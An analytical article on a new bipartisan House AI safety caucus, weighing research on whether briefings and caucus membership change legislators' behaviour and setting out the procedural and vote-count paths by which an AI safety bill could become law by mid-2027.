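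The caucus endorsed the bill, and the bill's provisions became law, but the endorsement may not have made much difference, and there is no good evidence that the bill would have failed without it. Congress enacted the provisions as a small part of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a large package with many supporters. The change was also popular and hard to argue against. The caucus listed five veterans' bills that it had endorsed in this Congress, and it marked only this one as law. If its support were decisive, more of the others would probably have passed.

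The caucus may have had more influence on a bill that has not passed. In November 2026 four Senate committee leaders, two from each party, came to the House to ask for the caucus's support on a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The caucus says that many parts of its framework are in the Senate text. The senators had nothing to gain from courting the group unless they thought it could deliver votes, so their visit is better evidence of its influence than another endorsement would be. The caucus had also written down what it wanted before the visit, which gave the senators specific proposals to adopt.

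### What a briefing can change

Political scientists have tested whether briefings, the new caucus's main tool, affect what legislators do. Adam Zelizer ran the best experiment on this in 2015, while working as an unpaid intern for the veterans' affairs caucus of a southern state legislature.

Zelizer met about 75 legislators. From briefings he had prepared on 16 real bills, he chose four at random for each legislator, with a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion for the four. The random choice let him compare legislators who had heard about a bill with similar ones who had not. He said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), a podcast interview, that about one extra legislator cosponsored a bill for every 20 briefed on it.

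His first paper on the experiment, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, finds that legislators were 60% more likely, in relative terms, to support a bill after a briefing. The two figures are consistent if about 8% would have supported it anyway and 13% did so after a briefing. One briefing was critical because the bill had a drafting flaw, and legislators who received it became less likely to support that bill, which shows they were responding to the content of the briefing and not just to the attention.

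In 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment in a legislature where members shared offices in pairs, to see whether information from a briefing spread between office-mates. The effect on the office-mate was about 60% as large as the effect on the legislator he briefed.

If those rates held in the House, briefing 100 members on an AI bill would gain about five cosponsors directly and perhaps three more through colleagues. That would be worthwhile for a small group, but a bill needs a majority on the floor to pass. House members have separate offices, which probably slows the spread of information between them. Zelizer also warned that information would spread less on contested subjects, where legislators already know more. Veterans' bills are among the least controversial, and one of those he studied still failed because it would have cost the state around $500,000.

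Christian Fong studied how expertise spreads in Congress by looking at members who joined a committee mid-term, usually because somebody had died, resigned or moved, so little else changed at the same time. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. They had already agreed on 73% of votes, so the extra four were a fair share of the votes on which they would otherwise have disagreed.

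Fong's result suggests that the caucus will do better if members from the committees of jurisdiction do the explaining. A Republican who often works with Obernolte might follow his lead on an AI bill, even without attending caucus events, because Obernolte sits on Energy and Commerce and has studied the subject. Caucuses may help with this. Ringe and Victor's *Bridging the Information Gap* (2013), which covers the US House and the European Parliament, argues that such groups spread information because they cut across parties and committees.

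### Do caucus members pass more bills?

Some research finds that well-connected members of caucuses are more effective legislators. *Are networked legislators better at their jobs?* (2020) mapped shared membership of House caucuses from 1993 to 2016 and found that members with links to other well-connected members were better at moving their bills forward. Future Caucus, which supports groups for younger state legislators, promotes a similar finding. An analysis of the careers of nearly 300 of its members found them 24% more effective than comparable lawmakers in states with no such group.

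Both results have a selection problem because legislators choose whether to join. Energetic, sociable legislators who are keen to pass laws will probably join more caucuses and also pass more laws, so caucus members would look more effective even if the groups added nothing. The problem is worse for AI groups because the same people keep joining them. DLA Piper's *US House of Representatives launches AI task force* noted that many of the 2024 task force's members already belonged to the Congressional AI Caucus.

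Comparing the same person before and after joining avoids part of this problem. Clarke, Volden and Wiseman (2023), in *The Conditional Lawmaking Benefits of Party Faction Membership in Congress*, did this for the nine largest ideological caucuses in the House between 1995 and 2018. They used a score that rises as a member's bills get further through Congress and gives more weight to important bills. The average score in each Congress is 1. They also controlled for factors such as seniority and committee chairmanships, which make it easier to pass bills regardless of caucus membership.

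Joining a caucus raised a member's score by only 0.05 on average, too little to distinguish from zero. Among minority-party members, however, joining was associated with a gain of about 50% over that party's usual score of 0.42. About half of minority-party caucus members got a substantive bill through the House, compared with a third of those outside the caucuses. Majority-party members gained nothing and may have lost a little. Clarke and colleagues suggest this is because majority leaders can hold back groups that compete with their agenda, while minority leaders have little power to do so.

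If the same pattern applied, the new caucus would help its eight Republicans most after January, when they move into the minority, and do little for its 21 Democrats, who will be in the majority. But the nine caucuses were single-party groups formed around an ideology, and some had their own staff. A bipartisan group on one subject threatens party leaders less, so its members in the majority might not face the same resistance. It also has fewer resources to share.

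Comparing members' records before and after they joined does not completely solve the selection problem either, because interest can grow just before someone joins. Nathaniel Moran, for example, was working on AI legislation months before he helped launch the caucus. If he passes an AI law in 2027, the caucus would appear responsible for an improvement that started before it existed. A better test would be whether a member who had shown no interest in AI before joining cosponsors a safety bill after a caucus briefing. Mike Flood, Pat Harrigan, Mike Kennedy and Blake Moore would be good people to watch because they have not sponsored any of the main AI safety bills.

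## From caucus endorsement to law in 2027

Don Beyer, one of the caucus's co-chairs, hopes to get an AI safety bill to the president's desk in the first half of 2027. The 120th Congress opens on 3 January, which leaves a little under six months. Pending bills lapse that day, along with their cosponsorships and any committee approvals.

A bill that lapses at the end of one Congress can become law early in the next. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the law on sexual deepfakes, in December 2024, but that Congress ended before the House voted on it. Senator Ted Cruz reintroduced it in January 2025, both chambers had passed it by the end of April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Beyer's timetable is therefore possible, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act had almost no opponents, and an AI safety bill would go to a president who has called the danger a hoax.

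### The new majorities

Democrats won both chambers in November. They will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them, to the Republicans' 44. In the House they had secured at least 258 of the 435 seats by 22 November, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The calculations below use NBC News' estimate of a final House result of 259 to 176, reported in Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (2026).

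Solender reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". In January Johnson will lose the power to keep AI bills off the floor. His likely successor is Hakeem Jeffries, who set up the Democrats' AI commission. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democrats now argue that the rapid growth of AI requires action. The next House leadership will probably be much more willing to legislate on AI than the present one.

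### From introduction to a House vote

Suppose Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer introduce the SAFE AI Act in January and the caucus endorses it the same day. The Speaker would then refer the bill to committees, most likely Energy and Commerce and Science, and the section on developers' liability could bring in Judiciary. Each additional committee chair could delay the bill, although the Speaker can set a deadline.

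A committee that wants to advance the bill usually holds a hearing and then a markup, where members debate amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full House. The caucus could probably help most at this stage. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who both sit on Energy and Commerce, could settle their differences privately before the markup. They would still need Frank Pallone, the committee's likely chair and not a caucus member, to schedule it.

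From there a bill can reach a House vote in three main ways.

| Route | Who starts it | Support needed | What the caucus could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the rules | The majority's leaders | Two thirds of those voting | Evidence that enough Republicans will vote yes |
| A rule from the Rules Committee | The majority's leaders, through the committee | A simple majority for the rule, then for the bill | Amendments that members of both parties have agreed |
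| Discharge petition | Any member | 218 signatures, then simple majorities | Up to 29 signatures, and help finding the rest |

The House can pass a bill quickly by suspending the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments. It passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act this way. If all 435 members voted, an AI safety bill would need 290 votes to reach the required two-thirds, so at least 31 Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Leaders rarely schedule a bill under suspension if they think it might fail, and a list of Republican cosponsors would help persuade them that it would pass.

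Most contested bills go through the Rules Committee, which the Speaker's party controls. The committee writes a resolution, called a rule, that sets the length of the debate and the amendments members may offer. The House votes on the rule and then on the bill, each by a simple majority. Democrats could pass the SAFE AI Act this way without any Republican votes, even if 41 of their own members voted against it.

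A discharge petition takes a bill away from a committee that will not act on it. Under current rules, members can start one after the committee has had the bill for 30 legislative days, or days when the House is in session. A bill introduced in January would probably not qualify until spring. The petition then needs signatures from 218 members, a majority of the full House. Even if every caucus member returned in January and signed, the petition would be 189 signatures short.

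Signatures on a discharge petition are public, and members of the majority are usually reluctant to defy their leaders by signing one. The caucus's 21 Democrats may accomplish more by asking Pallone for a markup than by threatening to bypass him. A petition would make more sense if Democratic leaders preferred campaigning on AI to passing a compromise.

### Sixty votes in the Senate

The Senate can pass most bills by a simple majority, but only after it ends debate. Opponents can prolong the debate to prevent a vote, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending a filibuster takes a procedure called cloture, which normally needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. The Democrats have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to vote with them.

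Cloture also takes time. Senators file a motion, wait a day, vote, and can then debate for up to 30 more hours. Opponents can force this process twice, first on whether to take up the bill and then on the bill itself, which can occupy the Senate for more than a week. The Senate can avoid cloture by passing a bill by unanimous consent, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but any one senator can prevent this by objecting.

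The House caucus cannot supply any of the four Senate votes directly, but its Republicans can talk to senators from their own states, and a House bill with real Republican support would be easier for a Republican senator to defend. The best candidate for the first of the four votes is Josh Hawley of Missouri, who already has a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI systems, and developers could not release a system without taking part. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter that Solender quotes. Under both their bill and the SAFE AI Act, the government does the testing. But the House bill relies on the Commerce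 Department, so anyone combining the two would have to choose an agency, and committees tend to favour the agencies they oversee.

Meanwhile, Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was working on a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was also involved in the talks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Less than three weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold, "We don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and said that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

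The talks stalled even though there had just been a run of alarming news about AI and a Republican committee chair was saying he wanted a bill, which suggests that the disagreement was about more than timing. In January Cruz will lose his chair and Thune will no longer be majority leader. Democrats will be able to bring up a bill without either of them, but either's support could win over several other Republicans. A bill that Thune accepted would probably have little trouble reaching 60 votes.

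### Who will handle AI

On 19 November, the day the House caucus launched, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed that the Senate consider a select committee on AI. He made the proposal in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates to lead the new Democratic majority (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Hickenlooper wanted the next leader to have "a day-one plan for responsible regulation" that included independent evaluation of AI companies. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

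Other Democrats had made similar proposals. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a select committee that would cover national security, jobs, children, elections, privacy and energy demand, among other subjects (Office of Senator Gallego). In the House, Ted Lieu, a caucus member, privately suggested a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders (Solender).

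Cruz objected to Hickenlooper's proposal. He has an obvious institutional reason, since a new panel could take work and attention away from the Commerce Committee. There is also a practical case against it. Setting up the committee could easily take until spring, because the Senate would have to agree on its powers, appoint members and hire staff. Select committees often can't send bills to the floor, and existing chairs might use the new inquiry as a reason to wait.

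A select committee could still be useful if it had subpoena power, because it could compel answers from companies, while the caucus can only request them. Hickenlooper said it would complement the existing committees. He also wrote that it would help position Democrats as "the party Americans trust". That may appeal to his colleagues, but it would make it harder to attract the four Republicans they need.

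Van Hollen replied with his own plan. He would move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, have existing committees oversee the industry and set up a joint committee with the House (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He supports mandatory independent evaluations and holding developers liable for the risks they create, which both resemble parts of the House proposals. He wants enforceable guardrails first and a longer-term framework later, an order that suits Beyer's timetable better than waiting for a new committee to report.

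The caucus also has competition in the House. In September, Suhas Subramanyam and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, partly to start work on a federal framework for AI. Subramanyam has since joined the safety caucus too, so the two groups may cooperate, but they could also back different bills.

### The Republican votes a bill would need

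The House and Senate must pass identical text before a bill can go to the president. Two thirds of those voting in each chamber can override a veto.

| Vote, if every member takes part | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House by a simple majority | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
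| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The caucus has eight Republicans, which is more than the bill would need for a House majority and about a quarter of the 31 needed to override a veto. Even if all eight return and vote to override, supporters will have to find another 23. Those figures assume that every Democrat votes yes. If ten voted no, perhaps because they thought the bill too weak, supporters would need 41 Republicans.

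Absences can help in an override because the threshold is two thirds of those voting. If 35 Republicans stayed away, 400 members would vote and 267 votes would be enough, which is the combined total of the 259 Democrats and the caucus's eight Republicans. Some Republicans might stay away to avoid voting against either the president or a popular bill, but 35 absences would be unlikely. Absences do not help with cloture, which normally needs 60 votes however many senators vote.

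A bill with enough Senate support to overcome a filibuster may also have enough to override a veto. Sarah Binder, a scholar of the filibuster at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are in the ideological centre. Twelve Republicans and 56 Democrats would make 68 votes, one more than an override requires.

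But a senator who votes for a bill may not vote to override a veto by their own party's leader. In January 2026 the House tried to override Trump's veto of a Colorado water bill that it had passed without opposition. Most Republicans voted to uphold the veto, and the attempt failed. Roughly three dozen Republicans voted to override, and that many would be enough in the new House if Democrats stayed united. But it is much easier for Republicans to oppose Trump over a local water project than over regulating an industry he has promised to protect.

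Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override Trump no longer looked inconceivable, especially on bills that return power from the presidency to Congress. An AI safety law could partly do that, because the administration already controls the release of some models under unpublished rules. Republicans who dislike regulation might still vote to replace a president's discretion with a procedure Congress has written.

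Supporters could instead look for a bill that Trump would sign. In return, he would most likely want the bill to preempt state AI laws, which many Democrats oppose. If that concession gained 80 Republican votes in the House and lost 80 Democratic ones, the total would still be 259. That is far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but no override would be needed if Trump signed the bill. The same trade would be harder in the Senate, because each lost Democratic vote would have to be replaced by an additional Republican one to reach 60.

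Democrats have no obvious procedural way around the president. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority, but most AI safety standards would not qualify. Abolishing the filibuster would remove the need for four Republican votes, but Trump could still veto the bill. Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish it, since a future Republican majority could then pass its own laws more easily.

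### The annual defence bill

Caucus members could also try to attach safety provisions to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The president is reluctant to veto a bill that sets policy and pay for the armed forces, and few members want to vote against it.

The defence bill for 2021 is an encouraging precedent. It carried four of the AI acts that the Senate AI Caucus counts as its own. Trump had not objected to those provisions, but he vetoed the bill in December 2020 over other matters, including legal protections for online platforms and the renaming of military bases. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, so the AI provisions became law.

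The caucus is reasonably well placed to use this route. George Whitesides, Jacobs and Pat Harrigan all sit on the House Armed Services Committee, which writes the House version of the bill. They could propose testing AI models for cyber and military risks, or requiring reports of incidents that affect national security. General liability for AI developers would be harder to include. Pallone could also still block an AI provision, because the leaders who negotiate the final text usually consult the committee that handles a subject and often drop provisions its chair opposes.

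Supporters of preempting state laws can try to do so through the same bill, as Republicans considered in 2025. Caucus members might then have to accept preemption to keep their own provisions, or spend their effort keeping it out.

The defence bill also cannot meet Beyer's deadline. The Armed Services committees usually draft it in spring or summer, and in recent years presidents have signed it in December. A safety provision in the new Congress's first defence bill would probably become law at the end of 2027, about six months later than he hopes.

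### The chances of a bill by the end of June

Supporters have a stronger case than they had a year ago. Polls show concern about AI among voters of both parties, and the July incidents gave Congress documented events to respond to. Members have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Many of the main safety proposals include incident reports and outside evaluation, so negotiators would already have common provisions to build a compromise on. Some of the industry also wants legislation. Two days after the election, the Chamber of Progress, a technology coalition, asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

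Another serious incident could speed up passage. Solender notes that bipartisan laws most commonly follow crises, and cites the gun safety law of 2022. Congress passed it about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. It won 15 Republican votes in the Senate but only 14 in the House. The same Republican support in 2027 would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, but not in the House. The senators who wrote the gun law could draw on ideas that Congress had debated for years. If the caucus agreed on an AI text before the next incident, that could save Congress weeks.

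The obstacles are mostly political. Casey Burgat, who directs the legislative affairs programme at George Washington University, told Stevenson that the majority's most immediate effect would be investigations, because he saw little room for bipartisan lawmaking. Democrats are also divided. In June, Roll Call described one group seeking compromise and another seeking sweeping regulation. The second group has less reason to settle for a modest bill now that Democrats have won the majority, but a bill still needs some Republican votes to pass the Senate.

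Industry spending could make those Republicans harder to find. Companies could block a bill that passes the House by keeping the number of supportive Republican senators below four. A senator facing a primary in 2028 may worry about the super PACs' money and Trump's endorsement.

A bill could reach Trump by 30 June if committees voted in March, the House in April and the Senate in May, and the two chambers agreed on a single text in June. The SAFE AI Act is unlikely to move that fast. Its sponsors were still asking for comments in December, and its government standards, liability rules and limits on the pace of development would each attract opposition. The revised FRONTIER Act is less demanding but has no Republican sponsor.

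A short bill on incident reporting would have a better chance. Obernolte, Trahan and Nathaniel Moran have all proposed some form of it, the administration is building a reporting system, and large developers already report to California. The bill would leave out most of what the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want, and some Democrats would worry that Congress would do nothing more after passing it. But it could realistically win over four Republican senators by June, and Trump would have less reason to veto it.

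If Congress delivered a bill to the president on 30 June 2027, he would have until the end of 12 July to decide, since the Constitution gives him ten days, not counting Sundays. If he didn't sign or veto it, it would become law as long as Congress remained in session. Leaving it unsigned might be the least awkward choice for a president whose own officials want faster incident reports.
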